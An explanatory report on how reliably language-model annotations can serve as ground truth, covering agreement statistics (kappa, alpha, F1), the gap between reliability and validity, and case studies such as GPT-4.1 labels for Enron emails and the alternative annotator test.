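# Using language model labels as ground truth: how reliable they are and how to check them

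## How a language model labels a dataset and how agreement is measured

Text annotation, or labelling, means assigning a category or score to each item in a collection of texts. An email might be labelled "urgent" or "not urgent", and a student's goal might be scored from 0 to 2 for how specific it is. Social scientists label texts to count and compare them. Engineers label them to train classifiers (programs that sort new texts automatically) and to test systems they have already built. Until recently, people did the labelling. They were usually trained assistants, subject experts or crowd workers, and the cost kept most labelled datasets small.

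Since about 2023, many researchers have used large language models to label data. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take instructions in ordinary language and return text. They are very cheap to use. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) labelled 400 tweets for between one and two US cents, depending on the model. Researchers often use such labels as ground truth, which means they treat them as correct, but their decision to trust the labels can be wrong.

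### From codebook to stored label

Labeling starts with a codebook, the written definitions and rules that annotators must follow. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives the example of a codebook for scoring how specific university students are when they tell a simple chatbot their study goal for the week. A student who says "Prepare for the tutorial" gets 0, because the goal has no details. A student who names the Friday tutorial and promises to read "all the materials" gets 1, and one who commits to reading all five assigned articles gets 2.

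A vague codebook hurts a model's labels more than a person's. As Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) point out in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, a human annotator can ask what a rule means, while a model has only the text it is given. Clearer rules also help people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, rewrote one codebook with sharper definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, though two small older ones did worse with the longer instructions.

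A researcher who keeps revising the codebook can end up fitting its rules to the particular texts used for testing. To avoid this, *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes sorting the errors on a development set by cause, revising the codebook only where it has a recurring defect that can be fixed, and then testing the revised codebook on texts not used in the revision.

Researchers then turn the codebook into a prompt. Most systems accept a system prompt for the standing instructions and a user prompt for the text to label. Kurniawan and colleagues asked the model for a 1 if a tweet named a specific cyber threat, such as a particular vulnerability or piece of malware, and a 0 for general commentary, marketing or job postings. Their prompt also told the model to answer 0 when uncertain and to output only the digit. The instruction about uncertainty affects the labels because it pushes every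 borderline tweet toward 0.

A short program then sends the texts to the model, one at a time or in batches. Researchers usually set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero or close to it. Batching can also change the labels. When Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, put six tweets into each prompt instead of one, the share labelled offensive fell by 5.9 percentage points on average.

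The model returns text, which a program has to parse into a label. A model asked for a score may return "two" or a sentence with a 2 in it. Many services now offer structured output, which forces the answer into a fixed format such as an integer from 0 to 2. Without it, the researcher writes rules for matching the text to a label. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) converted each answer to lower case, stripped the punctuation and looked for one of the permitted labels. When a model reasoned before answering, the parser read the last line, and if that failed, it took the last valid label anywhere in the text.

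Some answers contain no label because the model declined or a content filter blocked the text. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) found one published study that dropped such posts and another that repeated the prompt until the model returned a number. If sensitive posts trigger more refusals, dropping the unlabeled posts leaves sensitive ones underrepresented in the dataset.

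Finally, the program stores each label with the identifier of its text and enough information to repeat the run. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which labelled large collections of chatbot conversations, recorded the provider, the model family, the interface and prompt versions, the rules for retrying failed requests and the results of the parser checks. Companies revise and withdraw their models, so labels stored without this record may be impossible to reproduce a year later.

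### Counting agreement

Researchers check a model's labels by comparing them with another annotator's. The obvious measure is percent agreement, the share of items that both annotators labeled the same way. Suppose two annotators, human or model, sort 1,000 emails. Each marks 100 as urgent, and 50 emails are marked urgent by both. They also agree on the 850 that neither marked urgent, so their percent agreement is 90%.

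| | B: urgent | B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A: not urgent | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A and B gave the same label to 50 + 850 = 900 emails, so agreement is 90%. But B marked only half of the emails that A marked urgent. Almost all of the agreement comes from the 850 emails that neither marked. If two annotators each marked 10% of the emails at random, we would expect both to mark 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the emails and neither to mark 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

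Cohen's kappa takes this into account. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the emails, this is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The annotators' agreement was a little under halfway from chance to perfect.

If annotator A marks 100 of 1,000 emails as urgent and annotator B marks none, they agree on 90% of the emails. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. If each annotator instead marks 500 emails as urgent, with 450 in common, they still agree on 90%, but chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. Because 90% agreement is compatible with such different kappas, it is a poor measure of how well annotators agree on a rare category.

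Real data show the same pattern. Nakamura and colleagues had three coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Pairs of coders agreed on average 90% of the time about whether a text dealt with commercial issues, but the chance-corrected score was 0.37. For fiscal policy, average agreement was 88% and the chance-corrected score was 0.73.

Those scores are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

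α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels would differ. For the emails, alpha is also 0.44. Alpha is useful where kappa does not fit, because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also treat 0 versus 2 as a larger disagreement than 1 versus 2.

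Statisticians have long complained that kappa depends on prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to the category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the shared verdicts were "yes". Rearranging the data so that the shared verdicts split almost evenly between "yes" and "no" raised kappa to 0.77, with agreement still at 88%.

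One remedy is an adjusted kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%, as if both categories were equally common. It gives 0.80 for the emails, but it also gives 0.80 to the annotator who never flags anything, so it doesn't show whether an annotator can identify the rare category. When kappa is low on a rare category, it is better to check the table of counts. Sample size also matters, because, as Nakamura and colleagues note, a single changed label can shift alpha considerably when there are 100 texts and only a handful of positives.

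Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. It grades values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review of methods, found that most studies in its field relied on this scale, though Landis and Koch had described it as an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their paper. The grades are conventions and don't establish that a kappa is high enough for a given purpose. The two email datasets with 90% agreement would get different grades only because urgent mail is rarer in one of them.

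Kappa and alpha treat annotators as equals. Once a researcher decides that A's labels are the ground truth, more specific questions open up about B. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right: 50 of B's 100, or 50%. Recall is the share of true items that B flagged, again 50 of 100. The F1 score combines them,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and is also 0.50 here. It leaves the 850 emails that neither annotator marked out of the calculation, so they cannot inflate it. The false-positive rate is the share of non-urgent emails that B wrongly flags, 50 of 900, or 5.6%. That sounds small beside a precision of 50%, but the two numbers describe the same 50 mistakes.

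### Reliable labels and valid labels

A labelling procedure is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if the answer captures what the researcher meant to measure. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) follows the standard textbook view that reliability is a prerequisite for validity. For example, a bathroom scale that shows the same person a different weight each minute can't be a valid measure of weight. Reliability isn't sufficient, though, because a scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but still wrong.

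Language models can make consistent errors. When Fang and colleagues ran an early prompt on ten student conversations, the model's scores matched the experts' on three and were exactly one point too high on the other seven. Its written explanations suggested that it was giving credit for measurable and actionable goals, which the codebook did not count as specificity. Running the same prompt again at temperature zero would probably have reproduced the mistake.

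Reiter and colleagues measured several kinds of consistency separately, on a larger scale. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs differed in ordinary choices: whether to ask about the two categories together or separately, whether to send one tweet or six at a time, and whether to request a confidence score. Median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design (using a version of the statistic for more than two runs), 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 against the majority label from human annotators. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% depending on the combination of model and design. Repeating a single combination would have produced stable labels without revealing this range.

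In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), Batzdorfer and Santagiustina studied 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation. The senders had also answered survey questions about their concerns. A model scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable systems. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability coefficient above 0.99, but the scores' correlation with the senders' own survey answers was only between 0.03 and 0.18.

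The model may still have read the texts correctly. It rated how prominent a concern was in a public document, while survey respondents reported how strongly they held it, and an industry association may have reasons to write one thing and report another in the survey. But anyone who used the scores as a stand-in for the organisations' survey answers would have been badly wrong, and repeating the run could not have revealed the error.

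Validity is also harder to test, because the true label is usually unknown. As Cheng and colleagues stress, researchers measure agreement with a human reference and hope that it reflects agreement with the truth. Suppose people mislabel 10% of items in a two-category task, and a model labels 95% correctly, with mistakes independent of theirs. The model will match the human label on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of items. The comparison makes the model look less accurate than the people, although it is more accurate. If the model and the people tend to make the same mistakes, agreement instead overstates the accuracy of both.

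### Which errors matter for which use

Whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on how the labels are used, for example to train a classifier, score another system or measure some quantity in the world.

Random label errors do the least harm when the labels are used for training, because a classifier learns from thousands of examples and the errors partly cancel out. Kurniawan and colleagues had a model label 11,451 tweets and trained four small classifiers only on those labels. On 400 separate tweets with human labels, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.93, about 98% of what the same classifiers achieved after training on 1,497 human-labelled tweets. For one classifier, cutting the model-labelled set to the size of the human-labelled one lowered F1 from 0.924 to 0.902.

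The test was somewhat easy, since the researchers had removed the tweets on which their two human annotators disagreed. Precision fell in all four classifiers, by as much as six points, while recall hardly changed in three and rose in the fourth. The labelling model also had higher recall (0.94) than precision (0.91) on a sample of these tweets, and classifiers learn consistent tendencies in their training labels. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) reports a stronger version of this effect. Classifiers trained on model labels for themes such as self-esteem had high recall and low precision at natural frequencies, and so reproduced the labelling model's tendencies.

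There is less room for label errors when the labels are used to score another system, because those errors count as the system's. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a flawless diagnostic system and scored it against imperfect labels. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, labels that catch every true case but have a false-positive rate of 10% will mark 1,900 patients as ill. The flawless system flags only the 1,000 who are ill, so its recall appears to be 1,000 / 1,900, or about 53%.

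When a system's score is the share of its answers that a model judges correct, the expected score depends on the system's true accuracy and the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 62%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the judge is more lenient towards one system than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates on a small set with human labels and using them to correct the score.

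The same arithmetic governs measurement, where the researcher wants a total and may not care about any single label:

measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use it at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks the rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% roughly doubles the estimate, and about half of the flagged views are false alarms. Missed cases matter much less here: a recall of 90% lowers the true-positive part of the estimate by a tenth. Solving the equation for the true share gives a correction,

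true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

but it needs good estimates of both rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, people would have to check about a thousand harmless items to expect a single mistake.

Errors can also cancel out. Kotte tested a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 500 tweets, of which 43.0% were hateful according to the human labels. The model also labeled 43.0% as hateful, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. A moderator could not use these labels to decide which tweets to remove. The overall share would also be wrong in a collection with fewer hateful tweets. If 10% were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, the model would label 28% as hateful.

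### How often researchers check

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues replicated 37 labelling tasks from social science and reviewed the advice available to researchers. They searched five databases, found 1,592 papers and kept the 93 that tested language models as annotators in social science or gave guidance on using them. These papers date from 2022 to 2025. Eighty-five recommended model labelling, at least under some conditions, and eight advised against it. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 (56.5%) did not address validation. They found only four papers that mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in later statistical analysis.

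Those 93 papers are mostly about method. Desai and colleagues studied applied research in eight flagship social science journals and found 27 papers with 50 tasks in which a model produced a measurement, nearly all of them labelling tasks. Only eight of the 50 tasks had no reported validation, far fewer than the methods literature might suggest. But in 29 tasks the researchers named the concept with a word or short phrase and never defined it, and they reported how they had turned the model's answers into labels for only six. One human check covered 50 of 68,000 posts, a sample that would contain about one true example of a category with a prevalence of 2%. When researchers compared model labels with a reference, they mostly reported correlations or percent agreement, and on percent agreement an annotator who never marks an email urgent can score 90%.

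## The Enron emails: labels from GPT-4.1 used as ground truth

Most company email is private, so researchers who build tools for it often use a public archive from Enron, an American energy-trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting scandal. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published Enron employees' mailboxes in 2003 while investigating energy markets in the western United States. According to the Library of Congress entry for the *Enron email dataset* (2015), the data covers about 150 users, mostly senior managers. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the data, and staff at the research institute SRI repaired it. The public version has no attachments, and some messages are missing because affected employees asked for their removal.

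Two papers on "the Enron corpus" may use quite different collections. Berry, Browne and Signer (2007), in *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set*, report 1.5 million emails on the regulator's website and 517,431 in the version distributed by Carnegie Mellon University. Klimt and Yang, in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, started from 619,446 raw messages and kept 200,399 after removing computer-generated folders, many of them full of duplicates. To build *EnronQA*, a question-answering benchmark, Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from 517,401 emails and removed more than half as near-duplicates, such as daily bulletins in which only the date and figures changed, leaving 228,098.

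None of these versions has labels for urgency, importance or the need for a reply. The closest substitute is the folders in which employees filed their mail. *The Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang, 2004) introduced the archive as a test bed for predicting which folder an email belongs in. *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models* (2022) also used folder names, because the dataset "lacks any official labels". But people file inconsistently. *Towards the Orwellian Nightmare* (Jabbari, Allison and colleagues, 2006) found that folders marked "Personal" held only a tiny percentage of their owners' personal emails, while other folders held only personal emails but had names that didn't indicate this.

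### How Argo used GPT-4.1

*Argo* (Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) is about labelling company email cheaply. The researchers estimate that using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion a month at current volumes. They worked with a large, unnamed email provider and chose five labels to suit its needs.

| Label | Values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1 to 5 | How important the email is overall |
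| Needs reply | yes/no | Whether the text asks for a reply, openly or by implication |
| Is urgent | yes/no | How soon the recipient should read it |
| Needs action | yes/no | Whether the recipient has to carry out a task for the sender |
| Needs scheduling | yes/no | Whether it calls for a meeting or chat soon |

For priority, Argo sends the email to a small language model and computes a confidence score from the probabilities of the model's output. If the score is below a threshold, Argo sends the email to a larger model, and so on. For the four yes/no labels, Argo converts the email once into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small neural network then predicts all four labels from the embedding.

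GPT-4.1 supplied the labels at every stage. Ray and colleagues first had it label 8,000 of the 40,000 emails in their version of the corpus, to see how the five labels overlap. They then used its labels to train the neural network and to choose which small models and thresholds Argo would use. For the final test, they drew 1,000 emails from the Enron corpus, 500 from Anthony Fauci's correspondence during the Covid-19 pandemic and 700 from Hillary Clinton's private server, and GPT-4.1 labelled these too. In operation, GPT-4.1 would provide new "golden labels" at least once a day to recalibrate the system.

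Ray and colleagues report no human labels for any of the three collections. They measure quality as the F1 score between Argo's labels and GPT-4.1's, averaged over the five labels. So "comparable quality" at 148 to 167 times lower cost means that Argo closely reproduces GPT-4.1's labels for less than 1% of the price. That is a real engineering result, and agreement with GPT-4.1 is the right measure for a company that has already tested GPT-4.1 on its own mail and is happy with it. But Ray and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1's labels as better than those from keyword rules and hand-built features, without comparing any of them with human labels.

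This also affects how to read the smaller findings. When the small models had to produce all the labels in one answer, F1 fell by 15% to 20%, which Ray and colleagues attribute to the models' limited reasoning ability. The drop means that the labels agreed less with GPT-4.1's. They may have become worse, or only different, as Reiter and colleagues' tweet labels did when the task design changed. When GPT-4.1 gave an email a priority of 4, it almost always marked it urgent too, with exceptions in fewer than 4% of cases. Ray and colleagues treat such patterns as a property of email and suggest using them to skip some labels. But a model that treats "urgent" and "high priority" as near-synonyms would produce the same pattern even if the recipients saw the emails differently.

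### The ceiling set by the labeller

Suppose GPT-4.1 is right about urgency on 850 of 1,000 emails, and a cheaper system agrees with it on 950. The label is yes/no, so whenever they disagree, exactly one is right. The cheaper system is therefore right on 800 emails if GPT-4.1 is right on all 50 disputed ones, and on 900 if GPT-4.1 is wrong on all 50. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, despite the 95% agreement.

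In general, if the labeller's accuracy is a, the two systems disagree on a share d of the emails, and the labeller is right on a share q of those disagreements, then

accuracy of the cheaper system = a + d × (1 − 2q)

If the disagreements fall at random, q is 0.85 and the cheaper system's accuracy is 81.5%. The formula also suggests an inexpensive check. A person who reads only the 50 disputed emails learns q, and with it which system is better and by how much, even if nobody knows how accurate either one is. (On a scale from 1 to 5 both can be wrong in different ways, so the reader has to count how often each is right.)

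A system that labels all 1,000 emails correctly agrees with GPT-4.1 on 850 of them, so it scores 85%, ten points below a system that is right on only 800. A flawless system's score equals GPT-4.1's own accuracy, and a system can score higher only by repeating some of GPT-4.1's mistakes.

The ceiling can be much lower for F1, the measure that Ray and colleagues used. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 emails are truly urgent, and GPT-4.1 flags 250, of which 150 are urgent. It has made 100 false alarms and 50 misses, so its accuracy is still 85%. A flawless system would flag the 200 urgent emails, including the 150 that GPT-4.1 also flagged. Its F1 against GPT-4.1's labels would be 2 × 150 / (200 + 250), or 0.67.

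Argo's evaluation uses an "oracle" as an upper bound on achievable quality. For each email, the oracle picks whichever small model gives the same label as GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 mislabels an email and four of the five small models label it correctly, the oracle picks the fifth model's wrong label.

*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) shows how far stored labels can be from what a user wants. Lucca runs an automated agent on a personal inbox in Italian and English. The agent had stored a type for every email, such as "request" or "newsletter", using keyword rules and, for some emails, an earlier language model. The agent would have scored perfectly against those stored labels. Lucca, who owns the inbox, then labelled 231 emails. The stored type was right on 28% of them, while calling every email an "update" would have been right on 57%. Part of the gap arose because 32 emails had a stored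 type that no longer existed, but without those emails the stored type was still right on only about 32%. Lucca sampled evenly across the stored types, so these figures don't give the error rate for the whole inbox.

### Where human annotators disagreed

People have labelled parts of the Enron corpus by hand, and their disagreements show which questions a reader can answer from the text of an email. In the largest of the early projects, four annotators working for Jabbari and colleagues sorted about 12,500 emails into business and personal. Two annotators labelled each email in a further set of 2,200. Both chose business for 82% and personal for 12%, and they disagreed on the remaining 6%.

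If the disagreements split evenly, chance agreement is 74.5% and kappa is about 0.76. The question was fairly easy, but careful people still disagreed on roughly 130 emails.

About a quarter of those were subscriptions. An employee might read the *New York Times* for business or personal reasons, whereas a daily energy report is clearly business and celebrity news is clearly personal. Another 18% concerned travel, where a hotel booking didn't show the purpose of the trip. In 13%, the annotators could not tell whether two employees were writing as colleagues or as friends, as in "shall we meet for a coffee at 2:00?" About 8% were about services for staff, such as a company running club looking for runners.

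More reading would not have settled most of these cases, because the missing fact was about the recipient. Other disagreements arose because the codebook left annotators unsure whether to classify an email that schedules a meeting by its form (scheduling) or by the meeting's topic. Jabbari and colleagues rewrote the categories so that only the topic counted, had five people label 150 emails, and report that agreement improved.

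Requests are harder, and they are close to what Argo's "needs action" label is meant to capture. For *Detecting Emails Containing Requests for Action* (2010), Lampert, Dale and Paris had three annotators mark whether each of 664 random Enron emails contained a request. Kappa was 0.68. All three agreed on 505 emails, and the researchers dropped the other 159, almost a quarter, before training and testing their classifier. Ray and colleagues cite this paper but did not compare GPT-4.1's labels with the annotators' labels.

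An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think*, lists eight kinds of email that are hard to label. "Please see attached" may or may not be a request to read the attachment. "Let me know if you have any questions" is usually a courtesy and occasionally a real request for comments. Instructions for a fire or another unlikely event ask for action that the reader will probably never take. Clearer guidelines raised agreement on which sentences contained a promise or other commitment from a kappa of 0.54 to 0.74. But the annotators never agreed on some emails, and Lampert and colleagues concluded that the decision was subjective and that software would have to adapt to each user.

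Some of their rules also depended on what the labels were for. They were designing a tool to highlight requests while someone reads an email, and they thought a missed task would do more harm than a false alarm, so they told annotators to lean towards "request". A tool that fills in a to-do list might need the opposite rule. GPT-4.1 has to label the same cases, and a one-line definition of "needs action" doesn't settle most of them.

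### Priority without the recipient

An email's priority and urgency depend on who is reading it, but GPT-4.1 had only the email. A notice that a server has failed is urgent for the engineer on duty but irrelevant to a lawyer who was copied in. Argo can use a recipient's job title or group, but only to save money at busy times, when a company may choose cheaper models or longer delays for some employees.

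One way around the problem is to define priority as what an informed stranger would say. *Annotation and Classification of an Email Importance Corpus* (Zhang and Xu, 2015) did this with 2,250 Enron emails. Five crowd workers rated each email as not important, normal or important. They had to imagine holding the recipient's position, such as chief executive or vice president. At least three of the five agreed on 1,921 emails (85%), but five people choosing at random among three options would produce such a majority 63% of the time.

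Zhang and Xu also asked an expert to look up the recipients' jobs and projects and label 150 of the emails. Kappa between the expert's labels and the crowd's majority labels was 0.80 for senior managers, 0.64 for middle managers and 0.78 for other employees. They drew the 150 from emails on which the workers had agreed about both importance and type, so the comparison left out emails that were harder to label. Only 140 of the 1,710 emails in that agreed set (about 8%) were labelled "important". Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the real recipients had no input into the labels.

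GPT-4.1's labels might be quite good if priority means what a stranger would judge it to be, and comparing them with a few hundred human ratings would show whether they are. But an email provider presumably wants labels that match its users' own judgment of priority. Only the users can supply those, and Enron's employees are no longer available to do so.

Lucca's inbox gives some idea of the difference, because its owner set the labels. The table compares three ways of predicting them: always giving the most common answer, using Google's Gemma 4 31B, and training a simple word-count classifier on the owner's labels. Lucca did not test GPT-4.1.

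| Label | Most common answer | Gemma 4 31B | Classifier trained on the owner's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (three levels) | 70% | 65% | 74% |
| Needs reply | 74% | 81% | 83% |
| Needs action within 48 hours | 91% | 84% | 93% |

Gemma did somewhat better on replies than always giving the most common answer would, and worse on urgency and action. It is still of some use on urgency, because it finds some urgent emails and always giving the most common answer would find none. With 231 emails, the 95% interval for Gemma's urgency score is also wide, from 58% to 72%. The owner's labels were not independent of language models, because Lucca mostly confirmed or corrected labels that models had proposed. In the first round, Lucca left 104 of 115 proposed urgency labels unchanged. Two people later labelled 60 emails blind and agreed well with the owner on type, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.86,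 but an outsider can judge type far more easily than urgency.

Some information missing from an email's text can be found elsewhere in the mailbox. The best generative model identified the sender's relationship to the mailbox owner, such as client or supplier, in 60% of cases. For the 63% of emails where the mailbox held another email from the same address, copying the relationship from that other email was right 98.6% of the time.

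The Enron archive preserves many of the recipients' replies, which are some evidence of what they wanted. Klimt and Yang found that about 62% of the messages in their cleaned version belonged to a thread. A researcher could compare GPT-4.1's "needs reply" label with whether the recipient replied. This would be a rough check, since people also answer by phone or forget to answer. It would be a worse check on importance labels, because, as Zhang and Xu point out, people often reply to a social greeting but merely remember a work reminder, though the reminder matters more.

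### Whether models had already read the emails

The Enron emails have been public since 2003, so they may well be in a model's training data. They are certainly in the training data of some models, because the Pile, a large public collection of training text, includes them. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) records that EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, trained GPT-Neo and the Pythia models on the Pile. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) used the emails to test whether GPT-Neo would reveal people's email addresses, and *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) repeated earlier tests of this kind with GPT-J, which was also trained on the Pile. The emails are probably in GPT-4.1's training data too, but OpenAI has not published that data, so this is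 unconfirmed.

Ryan and colleagues provide some evidence that models exposed to the emails do not recall them in detail. Systems answering *EnronQA*'s questions without looking up the email scored below 5%, whereas such systems can score above 60% on other popular benchmarks. But the researchers had removed every question that either of two language models could answer without the email, so the low scores are partly a result of that filtering.

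Memorising the archive would not give a model the right urgency labels, because the archive never had any. Hindsight seems a more plausible problem. A model trained on accounts of Enron's collapse may give high priority to an email about a partnership that later became notorious, even if its recipient in 2000 considered it routine. Human annotators can do the same. One of the two people who sorted 4,936 emails into topics for Berry and colleagues was a research associate familiar with the Enron story. Hindsight would not help with a new email in a private inbox, but all three of Argo's test collections are well-known public archives.

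### An agreement table with four emails

Reporting a human check is not enough if the check is very small. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the tone of more than 600 emails that people and language models wrote in a game about workplace conflicts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored every paragraph from 1 to 7 for empathy and for formality, and the researchers averaged the scores for each email. They found that the models' emails were formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied more. A caption in the main text mentions "good agreement" between the model and human annotators.

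Two people and the model scored the same four emails, as described in an appendix. In the appendix text, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.620 for empathy and 0.429 for formality, but in the table beside it the values are 0.595 and 0.578. The rank correlations also differ between the text and the table. Each figure pools the two people and the model, so the two people could agree with each other while the model agrees with neither.

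Four emails would be too few for a useful check even if the figures were consistent. If two annotators rank four emails identically and one then swaps two neighbours, their rank correlation drops from 1 to 0.8. Three annotators ranking the emails at random would reach an average correlation of 0.6, the lowest value Nguyen and colleagues report, about 7% of the time. The number of emails a check needs depends on how rare the category is and how precise the answer has to be, and a later section on news about the Federal Reserve includes the calculation.

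The broad finding about tone may well be right. One player declined a new employee's request for a private office with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem", which is easy to place on either scale without an agreement statistic. The study's finer comparisons depend much more on the labels. Nguyen and colleagues also had Gemini score tact and conclude that stronger models prefer more tactful emails than weaker ones do. In one comparison, the gap is 0.76 points on the seven-point scale. They support the tact scores by citing high correlations with two other language models' scores, but those correlations would also be high if all three models shared the same mistaken idea of tact.

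## Ten datasets: testing whether a model can stand in for human annotators

Ray and colleagues had no human labels to compare with GPT-4.1's. Researchers who have human labels still need to decide how closely a model must match them before it can replace human annotators. Perfect agreement is an unreasonable standard because people also disagree with each other, and the reasonable level differs from task to task.

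### ChatGPT against crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) was one of the first systematic comparisons. It appeared in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, and used 6,183 tweets and news articles. Most were about content moderation, which is how social media platforms decide which posts to remove or flag. The rest were tweets by members of the US Congress. Annotators judged whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, and what position it took on Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. They also judged whether it presented content moderation as a problem or a solution, and which of 14 policy frames it used.

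Trained political science students supplied the reference labels. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and crowd workers on Amazon's MTurk then labelled the texts using the same instructions. On average across the tasks, ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on MTurk.

Gilardi and colleagues counted only the texts on which both students agreed. Pairs of students gave the same label 79% of the time on average, so about a fifth of the texts were dropped, probably the harder ones. Because the students' labels served as the ground truth, the study could not have shown ChatGPT beating the students.

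ChatGPT beat the crowd workers, but it still wasn't accurate. On relevance, a yes/no question, it matched the students on 59% to 83% of texts, depending on the sample, where random guessing would match on about 50%. The lowest figure came from tweets posted in January 2023. ChatGPT often mislabelled the ones about the suspension of particular users, which Gilardi and colleagues attribute to a lack of examples in the prompt.

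They also reported that ChatGPT's "intercoder agreement" was higher than that of the trained students. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91% of texts at the default temperature and on 97% at a lower one, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. Two students are different people, so their agreement is some evidence that the text and the codebook support the label, whereas agreement between two runs of one model shows only that its labels are reliable, not that they are valid. If two runs agree on 97% of tweets in a yes/no task, they could both be right or both be wrong on each of those tweets, and exactly one of them is right on each of the rest, so their average accuracy could be anything from 1.5% to 98.5%.

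### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the model with individual human annotators because nobody knows what score is good enough ("is an F1 score of 0.6 sufficient?"). The model only has to do about as well as the extra annotator a project would otherwise hire.

The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items. Researchers leave out one of them, annotator j, and compute two scores for each item i:

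Mᵢⱼ = share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model

Hᵢⱼ = share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as annotator j

For ratings on a numerical scale, they use the distance from the remaining annotators' ratings instead. They then count how often each side did at least as well as the other:

ρⱼ(model) = share of items where Mᵢⱼ ≥ Hᵢⱼ

ρⱼ(human) = share of items where Hᵢⱼ ≥ Mᵢⱼ

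Ties count for both. Because the model is much cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues let it do slightly worse, by a margin ε. The model beats annotator j if the data show convincingly that

ρⱼ(model) > ρⱼ(human) − ε

They check this with a paired t-test. Each item gets a value d of 1 if annotator j was closer to the others, −1 if the model was closer, and 0 for a tie. With d̄ⱼ for the average of these values, sⱼ for their standard deviation and n for the number of items,

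tⱼ = (d̄ⱼ − ε) / (sⱼ / √n)

A strongly negative t counts as a win for the model. The researchers repeat the test for every annotator. Since running several tests gives the model several chances to win by luck, they apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which sets stricter limits on the p-values. The final result is the winning rate,

ω = number of annotators the model beats / number of annotators

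and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5. To compare models with each other, Calderon and colleagues average ρⱼ(model) over the annotators. This gives the probability that the model's label is at least as close to the others' labels as a randomly chosen annotator's is.

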